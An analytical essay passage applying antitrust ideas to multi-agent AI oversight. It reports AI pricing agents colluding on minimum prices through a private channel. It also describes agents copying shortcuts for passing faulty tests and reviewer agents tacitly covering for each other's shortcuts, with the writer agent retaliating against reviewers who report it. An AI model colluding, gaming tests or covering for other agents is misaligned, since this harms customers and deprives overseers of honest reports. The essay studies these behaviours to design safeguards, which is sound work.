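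### Agents that set prices

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which three to eight agents competed to sell the same product. All paid the same wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

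Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board, a form of stigmergy. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it. Sellers of identical products also match prices when they compete fiercely, because each undercuts the others until the price is close to cost. Copies of one model might also choose similar prices with no board at all. Anthropic doesn't report how many games it ran or how far prices stayed above 10, which one would need to know to distinguish collusion from competition. The private channel is therefore better evidence of collusion than the board.

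A public board can help customers find the lowest price, which is why courts usually prefer public data. But it also lets every seller notice a price cut immediately, so *L* is as short as possible. For agents that check prices constantly, making information public could help collusion more than it helps customers.

### What carries over to a team of agents

Competition law mostly doesn't restrict cooperation within a single company. In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because they share the same interests. Sixteen agents working for one operator are more like parts of one company than like rivals. The operator wants them to share plans, so it can't treat every such exchange as suspicious.

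The delay condition also assumes that a company can gain by cheating on the others. An agent that copies a teammate's shortcut doesn't need the teammate to promise it a reward, and it may gain nothing by dropping the shortcut later. Hiding what other agents do therefore won't make an agent give up a shortcut it already uses, though it can stop agents from seeing the shortcut in the first place.

The antitrust approach fits better when agents have a reason to betray each other. Suppose one agent writes code, several others review it, and they all tacitly overlook each other's shortcuts, though each reviewer would score higher by reporting them. If the writer learns immediately which reviewer reported it, it can retaliate by rejecting that reviewer's work. If the operator instead releases review results once a week, combined across at least five reviewers, the writer can't easily tell whom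 to punish. This would make honest reporting safer, but the operator would have to deliver urgent corrections separately, without naming the reviewer.

Sharing only aggregate figures could also limit copying. For example, a report that 30% of last week's submissions failed doesn't contain the code that made the others pass. But a report that 80% of agents skip a certain test could make skipping it seem normal.

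Delaying the release of shared data is less useful against contagion than against collusion. Old prices lose value as a market changes, but a trick for passing a faulty test works until someone fixes the test. The antitrust rules set a minimum age for data, while expiry in a memory store sets a maximum age. An operator could use both, for example by showing agents only performance records between 7 and 28 days old. Task claims and warnings about broken code have to be current, so a delay would make them useless.

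Removing names from shared records makes retaliation harder, but it doesn't stop an agent from copying what the records describe. It also prevents agents from judging whether a source is reliable. The operator could still keep the names in a log for investigators.
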